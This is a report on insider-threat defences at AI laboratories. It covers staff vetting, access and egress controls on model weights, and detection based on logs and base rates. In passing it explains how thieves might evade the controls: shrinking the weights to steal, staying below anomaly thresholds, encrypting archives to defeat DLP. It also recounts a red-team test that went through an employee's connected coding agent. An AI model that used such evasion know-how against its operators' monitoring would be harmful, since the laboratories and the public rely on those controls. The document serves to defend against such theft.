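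Background checks normally cover criminal records, education and past employment. In the United States, an employer must get an applicant's written permission before an outside firm runs such a check, and must let the applicant see the report before rejecting them because of it. In California, employers generally cannot ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. OpenAI tells applicants that it will consider qualified people with arrest or conviction records, as the law requires, but that they may lose an offer if their criminal history bears directly on duties such as protecting confidential information. A laboratory would learn much more about the risk of theft from forged qualifications or a hidden employer than from an old conviction for drunkenness.

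An honest person can have a conflict of interest, so the laboratory needs to ask about conflicts separately. AI researchers often hold university posts, advise start-ups or live with someone who works for a competitor. Banning all such ties would drive people away or lead them to hide the ties. A short declaration, updated every year, gives the team something to check, and a false answer is far more informative than the outside interest itself.

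### Checks during employment and at the end

A check at hiring goes out of date, and Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Repeating the screening every six months, as in RAND's SL3, is one way to address this. Michael Evanoff, chief security officer of the security-camera maker Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, favours stricter screening, according to Huxiu. He recommends financial, social and social-media checks for anyone joining a company involved in national security, lie-detector tests where necessary, and regular financial checks afterwards.

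Financial checks could reveal an unexplained payment or a debt that someone might exploit, but they also collect a lot of personal information about people who have done nothing wrong. A laboratory can limit the intrusion by checking only staff with sensitive access, such as engineers who can copy model weights. It can also ask staff to report approaches from outsiders and promise to help anyone whose family is threatened, because employees who expect to be fired for admitting they are being blackmailed have a strong reason to keep quiet.

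Lie detectors are a poor choice for screening. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from testing applicants or staff, with narrow exceptions such as an inquiry into a particular theft. Screening would also fail far more innocent people than spies. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supported. If the test were set to catch eight of the ten spies, it would also fail 1,598 innocent people, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. Personality tests, and any other screening for something as rare as espionage, have the same problem.

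Contractors can have as much access as employees, but another company hired them and holds their personnel files. The laboratory's contracts should call for equivalent checks, let the laboratory inspect the results, and require the supplier to report departures the same day. Anthropic's *Employee Candidate Privacy Notice* (2025), for people in the United Kingdom and the European Union, covers current and former contractors and agency staff as well as executives, employees and interns.

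The team should act before a departing employee's last day, because CERT's studies of past cases found that many people who take intellectual property do so within about a month of leaving. When someone resigns, the team can review the previous month's downloads and limit the person's access to what their remaining work requires. On the last day, it should close every account and collect every device. It must also find the passwords, keys and AI agents that the person created, because these can keep working after the person's account is closed.

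These measures cannot recover what a departing employee remembers. Most American laboratories are in California, where agreements not to work for a competitor are generally void, so a researcher can leave and join a rival immediately. Trade-secret law still forbids the researcher to use the old employer's confidential methods, but a violation is hard to prove when the method was never in a file.

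### Screening by nationality

The main argument for treating nationality as a risk is that foreign governments can coerce their citizens. OODA Loop, summarising a report by the news site Axios, mentions spies who pose as employees and genuine employees whom authoritarian home countries pressure into spying. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese researcher with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a colleague whose family lives in Ohio, even if the researcher has no wish to help.

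A laboratory that refused to hire such people would lose many of its candidates. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from MacroPolo, then a research group at the Paulson Institute, traced the education of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Among the top group working at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures are four years old and don't record citizenship, but they clearly show that American institutions depend on researchers educated in China.

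A rule based on nationality would also be a crude test. If, hypothetically, one in every 1,000 foreign-born researchers worked for a foreign state, refusing to hire any of them would turn away 999 honest people for every spy. It would also have missed the spy Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, because he was American.

American law leaves private employers little room to exclude staff by nationality or citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, with an exception for jobs that need a security clearance under a federal programme. Immigration law separately forbids most employers to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Many researchers are on temporary visas and so lack this second protection, but Title VII still covers them. These limits also apply when employers screen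 staff to comply with export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks placed unnecessary burdens on workers who were not citizens, including by requiring permanent residents to show a foreign passport.

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said that the order did not give details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company took both models offline altogether. Such an order would appear to cover a laboratory's own foreign researchers as well as its customers. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related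 to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A laboratory that relies on foreign staff now has reason to plan for another such order, including how it would determine who may use which models without asking people about their ancestry.

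The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, provides the best evidence of how broad suspicion affects researchers. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted by then. Many cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose ties to China but were not accused of passing on secrets. The department ended the programme but continued to prosecute espionage. It said at the time that its review had found no racial bias in its decisions, though grouping the cases under one name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

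*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. The survey also cannot separate the programme's effect from that of the pandemic or of worsening relations between the two countries. Still, fear on this scale matters even to a laboratory that cares only about security, because people who think their origin makes them suspects are less likely to report an approach by a foreign official. Those reports are among the most useful that an insider-risk team can get.

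A better policy is for the laboratory to ask everyone with the same access the same questions about undisclosed employers, foreign government funding and pressure on relatives. People from some countries will more often have something to declare, but the laboratory can then respond to what each person declares, perhaps by restricting one kind of access, instead of guessing from their nationality.

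### Proposals for clearance-like vetting

A private company cannot grant a government security clearance. A federal agency has to sponsor the person, normally for work on a government contract, and in most cases the person must be an American citizen. OpenAI asks for a clearance, or for willingness and eligibility to get one, in its advertisement for a senior investigator. If laboratories demanded the same of researchers, they would exclude much of the workforce that MacroPolo counted and wait months for many of the rest to be cleared.

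Several proposals, including RAND's SL4, therefore use the method of security-clearance vetting without requiring the clearance itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, recommends vetting adapted to sensitive AI access. It lists this among the measures that need cooperation between companies and government, but not among its ten most important priorities.

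Laboratories can call an applicant's references themselves. Government help would matter most for searching intelligence files, which laboratories cannot access, for links between the applicant and a foreign intelligence service. An agency could run that search and return a simple answer, but that answer may rest on secret information. A rejected applicant might then never learn what to dispute, and the laboratory could not tell a sound warning from a mistaken one.

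Nuclear power is a closer precedent than the military. Federal rules require the private companies that run American nuclear plants to vet anyone who will enter protected areas unescorted. The companies check identity, employment, credit and criminal history, using FBI records, and require a psychological assessment. Supervisors continue to observe people after they are cleared. Foreign citizens can qualify, and anyone turned down can learn why and ask for an impartial review. A laboratory could apply the same system to the few hundred people who can access its model weights, but Congress would probably first have to give AI companies access to FBI records. Laboratories could set up the right of appeal on their own.

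## Limiting what staff can reach

Vetting always leaves some chance that a trusted employee will steal, and the chance of a theft grows with each person who has access. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's report on model weights, gives an estimate. Suppose 50 people can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each one's honesty. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one of them steals is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With ten people it would be about 18 per cent.

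The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration, though Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people. Nevo also said that hundreds of people had access to the weights in 2024, even at the laboratories that took security most seriously.

Restricting access also makes a theft easier to notice. If 300 people each open the weights ten times a day, a thief's download is one event among some 3,000 legitimate ones, and an analyst is unlikely to spot it. With only 20 people opening them twice a week, there are about eight events each working day, so the analyst can read every one and ask about any that look odd.

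The number of places that hold a copy of the weights matters as much as the number of people who can reach them. If a researcher keeps the weights on a laptop, the central log will not record someone copying them from there. Nevo's starting point was therefore to put every copy into one system that checks permissions, records each use and prevents simple copying. Laboratories were still working towards this in 2024. In May 2025, researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, according to *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry task force on SL5 (Thiergart, 2025).

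### Temporary access with a second person's approval

Anthropic described its access controls when it activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Each access request leaves a record of who asked, why, who approved it and how long the access lasted. An investigator can compare this record with what the employee then did. Suppose an engineer gets two hours to fix a crash in one model and opens the files of another. If the engineer often works late and moves large files, software that only compares activity with the engineer's past behavior would treat this as normal, but the investigator would still see the mismatch.

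Requiring a second person to approve access requests adds little protection if that person agrees out of habit. Someone who gets 40 requests a day will probably stop reading the reasons, and a junior colleague may not feel able to refuse a senior one. Two dishonest employees can also approve each other's requests. A laboratory can reduce these problems by choosing the approver at random from people who understand the work but don't report to the person asking. It also needs an emergency route for nights when no approver answers, and someone should review every use of that route the next day.

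Making access permissions expire limits how long a stolen password is useful, but someone who copied data while the permission lasted can keep the copy. An intruder who already controls an employee's laptop can also wait for the employee to get approval and then use the open session.

Most reads of the weights involve no human request. Servers load them to answer users' questions, and training jobs load them to continue training. An engineer who can change the code on one of those servers could make it copy the weights elsewhere without requesting access. Two-party authorisation for people is therefore incomplete without control over the code that handles the weights.

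### Control over programs and code changes

Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold its weights and security systems, gives named teams ownership of critical parts, and requires a cryptographic signature on every change. These measures record who submitted each change and who reviewed it. In a case of sabotage like the one ByteDance alleged against its intern, the records could also help investigators trace a damaged training run to a particular edit.

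A signature identifies the key that signed the change, but someone other than the key's owner may have used it. Reviewers also miss harmful code, especially when it is only a few characters in a change of several thousand lines. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly in less sensitive files. This keeps engineers from waiting, but if Claude also wrote the change, it may miss the same problems in review that it missed while writing.

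Software allowlisting lets a computer run only programs that the company has approved. Anthropic uses it on staff devices together with endpoint detection, software that records activity and flags signs of compromise. Whenever allowlisting blocks a program, it logs the machine, the user and the file. Anthropic says the combination stops less sophisticated malware. Allowlisting suits researchers less well than people who use the same few programs every day, because researchers write new programs all the time. The laboratory has to approve general tools such as the Python programming language, and a script that steals files may then run under Python's approved name.

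Anthropic counted more than 100 controls and described many of them as established practice at other security-conscious organisations. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the first design. The company still planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses and to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It did not publish the number of exceptions, which would be one of the most useful figures for an outsider because a thief could use any route to the weights that the approval rules do not cover.

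### Separate repositories, and the one that OpenAI shared

A laboratory can limit the spread of its methods by keeping sensitive projects in separate code repositories, each with its own list of permitted readers. Each repository then records which accounts read or copied it, so an engineer who downloads another team's project is easy to spot.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, according to five people familiar with its practices. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Staff warned top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about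 keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about these risks.

The size and complexity of the monorepo may once have deterred thieves, who would have had to search it for the valuable parts. AI agents can now do that for them.

OpenAI replied that the monorepo holds only some of its code and does not include the model weights or other critical details of its models. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson said that OpenAI is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

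These accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI could keep most of its code in one place and its most sensitive work elsewhere, and the practices that worried staff in 2022 may have changed since. It is unclear how much a rival could learn from the code that all staff can still read.

An outside test in July 2026 provides better evidence of how easily someone could reach the monorepo. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) recounts how researchers at the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI's community forum and used a flaw in its login system to take over an employee's account. The employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code on GitHub. The researchers used this connection to submit a harmless proposed change to the monorepo less than 72 hours after they began. They did not read the source code, so the test does not show what they could have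 taken.

Many of GitHub's safeguards do not stop someone with access to a repository from reading all of it. A company can restrict a connected application to selected repositories and give it tokens (digital passes) that expire after an hour. But the permission covers a whole repository, so it cannot hide one folder of a monorepo from an application that can read the rest. Requiring the code's owners to approve changes does not limit reading either. A laboratory may carefully control who can edit its code but let everyone read it, even though read access matters more when the main risk is theft.

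Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania whom Plumb interviewed, advises security teams to start by working out everything that a coding agent's credential can read, change or connect to. Each agent should have its own identity with narrow, short-lived permissions, because an agent that uses an employee's account inherits all of their access. Sharing an account also makes it unclear from the log whether the employee or the agent opened a file, since both appear under the same name.

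OpenAI has begun to respond. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another internal "security sprint" with the outside firm Cathedral. Reassigning that many engineers is expensive, which suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how many people can still read code they don't need.

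Splitting the repositories does not fully limit access, because the same information may also be in a chat message, a slide or an AI assistant's search index. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend labelling files by sensitivity from ISL3 upwards and having the computer enforce the labels. At ISL4, the operating system keeps compartments separate, so that even an administrator of one cannot read the files of another. ISL4 also bans coding assistants that run outside the laboratory's own systems.

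### Restricted rooms

Physical separation protects what people say aloud, write on whiteboards and show on screens. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to a Financial Times article that Constantin summarises. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

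Badge readers record who opened a door and when. The team can compare these records with computer logs, and might find that someone logged in at a desk inside a restricted area on a day when their badge never opened the door to that area. Badge records are incomplete when people hold doors open for each other, and they don't show what someone did inside.

Restricting access to a room does little against a person who has a reason to be there. In October 2026 US authorities charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recorder that OpenAI had found in its executive conference room. A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the allegations are true, he could have passed a turnstile at the building's entrance, but a separate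 badge rule for the executive rooms might have stopped him or at least recorded his visit, and the AI tool should have had no access to travel plans that he did not need to see.

### How long a theft would take

Egress limits make use of the size of the weights. The time needed to remove a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = size / rate

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, occupies 2 terabytes (two trillion bytes) at two bytes per parameter. At eight bits per byte, that is 16 trillion bits, which a thief could send over a connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte (one million bytes) a second, the same transfer takes two million seconds, or about 23 days.

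The limit gives defenders time to spot a theft in the network's records, which show the destination and size of each transfer. A thief who used only a hundredth of the 1-megabyte limit to avoid notice would need more than six years to steal the model, by which time it would be obsolete.

In 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary. It expected eventually to set rates so low that even someone who had broken into much of its network would struggle to remove the weights undetected. The company did not publish the rate. It said the work had already required it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, which helped its detection and response. That understanding is useful even before the limit is tight, because a security team has to know the normal data flows to recognise an abnormal one.

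The 23-day estimate holds only if the limit meets three conditions, which a laboratory has to check. The limit must apply to all exits combined. If a thief can use ten exits, each with its own 1-megabyte limit, the transfer takes little more than two days. The limit must also count every kind of output, because a thief can encrypt the weights so that they look like something else. And it must apply wherever a copy of the weights exists, including at cloud companies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, such as access approval, audit logs and protections against insiders. Its list of examples doesn't mention egress limits, though it is not exhaustive.

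Laboratories also have to send new models to other data centres. They will not wait 23 days for each transfer, so they need a fast route, and a thief will look for it. Two-party authorisation matters more on that route than on almost any other. A person inside the data centre could avoid the network altogether by copying the 2 TB to a portable drive.

The thief may also not need the whole file. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, and Nevo noted that models reduced from 16 bits per parameter to four still work reasonably well. This would cut the theft from 23 days to about six. Many models also consist of several "experts", only some of which are used for a given question, and Nevo suggested that a thief might find an eighth of the model useful for a narrow purpose. Together, the two savings would reduce the 2 TB to 62.5 GB, which would take about 17 hours to steal. The theft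 would probably take longer than that, because the experts in most such models share other parts of the network and do not work alone. But a laboratory should base its limit on the smallest useful copy of the model, not the file on its server.

An attacker could also leave the weights where they are, ask the model a huge number of questions, and use the answers to train a copy. Some of the experts RAND consulted called this trivial, while others called it mathematically impossible. Nevo was unsure, but warned that someone inside the company's network could probably ask questions faster and with less monitoring than an outside customer.

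The table applies the same division to assets of different sizes, including algorithmic insights. Nevo suggested the rate of 100 bits a second for researchers who run their own code on the weights. The sizes are illustrative.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabyte a second | At 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 23 days | About 5,000 years |
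| Quantised model, half a byte per parameter | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 6 days | About 1,300 years |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | Under a second | 2 seconds | 44 hours |
| A few lines of code | 200 bytes | Under a second | Under a second | 16 seconds |

Thiergart said that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code. A cap on outbound data low enough to stop such a leak would also stop a researcher from sending an email. That leaves compartmentalisation as the way to protect algorithmic insights, but researchers object most to limits on people.

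### What the restrictions cost research

Limiting which code staff can read hurts debugging first. When a training run fails, the cause could be in the data, the network design, the code that spreads work across thousands of chips, or the chips themselves. An engineer who can read all the relevant code may find the fault in an hour, but one who can read only a quarter of it has to find out which team owns the rest and persuade someone there to look.

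The speed of approval clearly matters more than whether approval is required. Suppose 200 researchers each need two approvals a day. If each approval takes five minutes, they wait a total of 33 hours a day, roughly the working day of four people. If each takes an hour, they wait 400 hours, or a quarter of their combined working time. People can often do something else while they wait, so the real loss would be smaller.

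Separate compartments also lead to duplicated work. Two teams may spend a month on the same problem, or one may repeat an experiment that has already failed for the other. Failed experiments are especially easy to repeat because researchers rarely publish them.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, may need to read the internal numbers it produces as it works. Other safety researchers need the helpful-only versions that laboratories guard most closely. If security staff cut these researchers off, the laboratory may end up with a well-protected model that it understands poorly. Nevo listed interpretability researchers among those who need access, though people disagreed about whether some of their work requires reading large parts of the weights freely.

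Even some people who want strong security object to the strictest restrictions. Thiergart, whose task force is trying to make SL5 possible, thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of secret US government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable limits on flexibility at ISL3 and above, but very little burden at the two lower levels. Lost productivity is therefore a weak reason for leaving an old account open or giving the whole company access to a secret research document.

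### Can a laboratory afford the delay?

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that under intense competition AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect against America's most capable adversaries. On this view, a laboratory that accepts slower research will fall behind and lose its customers, staff and investors to a faster one. Protecting its secrets will then matter little, because nobody will want to steal them.

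Some evidence suggests that executives reason this way. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives with worries about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The warnings concerned monitoring rather than access to code, but the same deadline would be a reason to avoid any control that slows the work.

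The argument leaves out the effect of a theft on the laboratory's lead. Suppose the restrictions slow all research by 5 per cent, or about 18 days of progress a year, and a theft of the laboratory's methods would cut its lead over a rival by a year. The restrictions are then worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than five percentage points. If they slow research by 20 per cent, the reduction must exceed 20 points, which is much harder to believe. If a theft would cut the lead by only three months, the reduction must exceed 20 points even with a 5 per cent slowdown.

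All these inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts only the laboratory's own position in the race. An executive may still choose speed, because the delay is certain and immediate while the theft may never happen. The laboratory also bears the whole delay, whereas other people would suffer much of the harm if criminals or a hostile state misused a stolen model. DePue's description of the incentives may therefore be accurate, but it explains weak security better than it justifies it.

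Laboratories can also make the trade-off less severe because, as RAND observed, most uses of a model do not require the ability to copy it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out that weights must be on running computers for researchers and customers to use them, so a laboratory cannot simply store them offline.

Nevo proposed three ways for staff to work with the weights without being able to take them away:

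- Researchers run programs that security experts have already checked and that cannot release the weights. There might be 50 such programs for common tasks.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, which limits how much output can leave.
- The few people who need to work with the weights freely do so in an isolated room, and cannot take data out.

These measures give staff graded access. Most people would use the checked programs without waiting for anyone. The output limit would suit unusual experiments, and only a few people would face the inconvenience of the room.

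Sending graphs as data instead of pictures makes the output limit less restrictive. At 100 bits a second, a 100-kilobyte picture of a graph would take more than two hours to arrive. The same graph as 100 data points of 16 bits each would take 16 seconds, and the researcher's own computer could draw it. Nevo argued that people cannot meaningfully take in more than about 100 bits a second anyway.

Interpretability research is harder to do under a limit on outgoing data. If one layer of a model produces 10,000 numbers for each word fragment, at two bytes each, sending out the numbers for a single fragment would take nearly half an hour, and a study might need millions of fragments. The researcher would have to run the whole analysis on the secure server and send out only the conclusions. This is possible when the method is settled but awkward when the researcher is still working out what to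 look for. Such work probably belongs in the isolated room, or under a higher limit that needs a second person's approval.

Some newer chips can help enforce these arrangements by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, which runs only approved code. In 2024, OpenAI and Nevo considered this technology promising but immature. Insiders would still pose a risk because someone has to approve the code.

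Approving access requests faster is the cheapest improvement. A laboratory can keep approvers on duty in every time zone where its researchers work, approve a whole experiment at once instead of each file, and let software grant routine requests that match someone's current project. Automatic approval removes the second person's review, so it suits requests for a single dataset better than requests to copy the model weights.

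The measurements needed to judge these restrictions are mostly missing. Anthropic's 2025 account omits the number of people who can request the weights, the typical wait for approval and the research time lost to its controls. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted gave opinions but no figures on lost productivity, and Reuters' sources described what OpenAI staff could see without estimating the burden of restricting them. A laboratory with two-party authorisation already has some of the data, because its approval system records when each request arrived and when someone granted it. It could publish those waiting times without revealing anything useful to a thief, and compare how long teams take to fix failed training runs before and after a new restriction.

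## Turning records into alerts

Access controls cannot stop an engineer from stealing a file they have permission to read. To detect the theft, the laboratory depends on logs that record it and on software that can find those records among millions of harmless ones.

Suppose an engineer on the data-storage team opens a laptop at home on a Sunday evening. At 21:14 the engineer's account copies a folder of 212 files from another team's code repository. The folder contains the recipe for mixing an unreleased model's training data. Eleven minutes later a program on the laptop packs the files into a 3-megabyte archive, and the browser uploads it to a personal cloud account.

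### What each system records

Each of the laboratory's systems records only part of this:

| Source | Record of the Sunday event | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | The account logged in at 20:58 from its usual laptop, with a valid second factor | Whether the engineer was at the keyboard |
| Code and weight stores | The account copied 212 files from a repository it had never opened before | What happened to the copies |
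| Training clusters | No job used those files | Why the engineer wanted them |
| Laptop | A program created an archive, and the browser then read it | Anything done on a personal phone or computer |
| Network exit | 3 megabytes went to a consumer storage service | The contents, if the connection was encrypted |
| Chat and internal search | On Friday the account searched for the model's code name | Spoken conversations |
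| Door badges | The engineer's badge last opened an office door on Thursday | Anyone who followed a colleague through the door |

When someone copies a data recipe and no training job follows, that is useful evidence, because people who copy a recipe for work usually run something with it. An analyst can only tell that nothing ran if the cluster sends its logs to the same place as all the other logs. AI agents produce logs too, ideally under their own accounts.

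The network record may also be missing. Traffic from a laptop at home passes through the company's network exit only if the company routes it there. Otherwise the laptop's own software has to report the upload, and an engineer with administrator rights may be able to switch that software off. The security team should therefore set up a separate alert for any laptop that is online but has stopped sending logs.

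### How a SIEM joins the records

The identity system may list an engineer by email address, the repository by username and the door system by badge number. A SIEM, the software that gathers logs in one place, first has to match all three to one person. It also has to put every record on the same clock. If the repository's clock runs an hour fast, an upload made ten minutes after someone copied files from the repository will appear to come before the copying, and a search for copying followed by an upload will miss it.

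The SIEM then adds facts from other databases, such as which team owns the repository and which team the engineer belongs to, so it can search for combinations of events. None of the Sunday records is alarming alone, because people work at weekends, read other teams' code and use personal cloud storage. It is much more unusual for an account to copy another team's restricted code and upload a new archive to a personal account within an hour.

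The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, gives one of the more detailed public descriptions of how an AI developer combines its logs. According to the indictment, Google gathered badge times and locations, login IP addresses and two-factor records in one database, which software and analysts checked regularly. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from an IP address registered elsewhere, the system produced an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. Google also limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China and Iran.

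Prosecutors had a reason to make these defences sound good, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The design is still sensible, as it compares two records that an intruder would find hard to falsify together and produces an alert that an analyst can understand immediately.

### How software decides to raise an alert

Fixed rules are the simplest method. A detection engineer might write a rule that raises an alert if an account copies more than 100 files from another team's restricted repository and uploads anything to personal storage within an hour. The Sunday event meets every condition. Anyone can see why the rule fired, which helps when an investigator has to explain the case to a lawyer. But the rule covers only what its author thought of, and an insider who knows the threshold can avoid an alert by copying fewer files.

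Behaviour analytics replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison. A simple anomaly score, the z-score, measures how far today's activity is from a person's average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count, μ is the person's daily average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies from day to day. If the engineer opens an average of 60 files a day with a standard deviation of 38, then opening 212 gives z = (212 − 60) / 38 = 4. A team might set the alert to trigger at z = 3.

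If daily counts followed a bell curve, an honest person would exceed their average by more than three standard deviations on about one day in 740. In a company of 5,000 people, that makes about seven false alerts a day for one measure and about 135 a day for 20 measures. Extreme values are more common in real counts than the bell curve predicts, because a researcher may download nothing for two weeks and then a whole dataset.

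A patient thief can also stay under the threshold. Someone who opens 20 extra files a day adds only about half a point to the score, and after a few months the software will count those files in the person's average. Comparing people with colleagues in the same job partly solves this. If nobody else on the storage team has ever opened the data-mixing repository, opening even one file there is unusual.

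Data loss prevention (DLP) software examines what data is being transferred and where it is going. It may look for a confidentiality label, particular words, or a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It can then block the transfer, warn the user or just record the transfer. A fingerprint of a whole file no longer matches after someone changes a single character, so better systems fingerprint overlapping passages and can recognise a paragraph pasted into a new document. Putting the files in an encrypted archive defeats this too, unless software on the user's laptop inspects them first.

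Decoy files, which RAND's SL3 includes, are files that nobody has a reason to open. A laboratory could create a folder of plausible weights for a model that does not exist, or leave a fake password in a document, and raise an alert when anyone opens the folder or tries the password. These alerts are rare and usually worth reading, but backup programs and search indexers can trigger them because they open every file they can reach. An AI agent looking for something else may also open a decoy. Decoys do little against someone who already knows which files are real. The Sunday engineer, who searched for the model by its code name, might never come across one.

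### Why most alerts are false

Detection software has the same problem as lie-detector screening: when thieves are rare, most of its alerts concern innocent people. A laboratory with 5,000 staff and 250 working days a year has 1.25 million person-days to check. Suppose that 50 of those involve malicious activity, or one in 25,000. A detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious days and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest ones:

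- True alerts: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- False alerts: 1,249,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,250
- Share of alerts that are real: 45 / (45 + 1,250) ≈ 3.5 per cent

If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest days, it produces about 12,500 false alerts, and only about 0.4 per cent of its alerts are real.

People looking for something tend to ignore how rare it is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) examined its effect on software that detects computer intrusions and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

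If the laboratory's team improved its detector to catch all 50 malicious days, the share of real alerts would rise only from 3.5 to 3.8 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one honest day in 28,000. A vendor's claim that a product "detects 95 per cent of insider threats" is therefore close to useless without the false-positive rate, measured on staff who work like the laboratory's own.

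The same arithmetic shows why an alert should not be treated as evidence of guilt. If errors fell at random, about 1,100 of the 5,000 staff would set off at least one false alert in a year at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 4,600 would at a rate of 1 per cent.

The figure of 50 malicious days is a guess, since no laboratory knows how many thefts it has missed. One person may also account for several of those days. If five people each steal on ten days, the team needs to notice only one of those days per person, as long as it then checks that person's other days.

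### When a second signal helps

Requiring two signals can remove most false alerts. Suppose the team adds a second detector that also catches 90 per cent of malicious days but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, both will wrongly flag only 0.001 per cent of honest days.

| Rule | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share that are real |
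|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 0.1% false positives | 45 | 1,250 | 3.5% |
| Detector with 1% false positives | 45 | 12,500 | 0.4% |
| Both must fire, independent errors | About 40 | About 12 | 76% |
| Both must fire, but half the false alerts from the better detector also set off the other | About 40 | 625 | 6% |

The last row is often more realistic. An honest researcher with a deadline works late, copies large files and logs in from home, setting off three alerts with one harmless cause. A new laptop can trigger alerts for an unknown device, an unusual location and missing software on the same morning. Counting three such alerts as independent evidence would make an ordinary event look like near-certain theft.

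In the Sunday example, the number of files copied and the size of the archive are almost the same signal, because more files make a larger archive. The upload to a personal account adds more evidence, since a deadline does not explain it, and the absence of any training job also adds some. A detection engineer can test whether two signals are independent by sampling alerts that turned out to be harmless and counting how often the second signal was also present. If it appeared in half of them, its usual 1 per cent error rate does not apply.

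Requiring both signals also means missing some real thefts. In the table, true alerts fall from 45 to about 40, and the loss could be greater if a thief knows how to avoid one of the detectors. A triggered decoy or an attempt to copy weights should therefore be enough to raise an alert on its own.

The team can wait for more evidence on less urgent signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive while ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting until Monday to see whether an engineer opens more of another team's documents carries little risk. But waiting makes no sense during a fast transfer of model weights, which could finish in under half an hour.

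### What recent experiments found

Researchers have tested many detectors on the CERT insider threat dataset, a set of artificial logs made by the Carnegie Mellon University division that wrote the *Common Sense Guide*. Release 4.2, a common choice, simulates about 17 months at a company with 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious.

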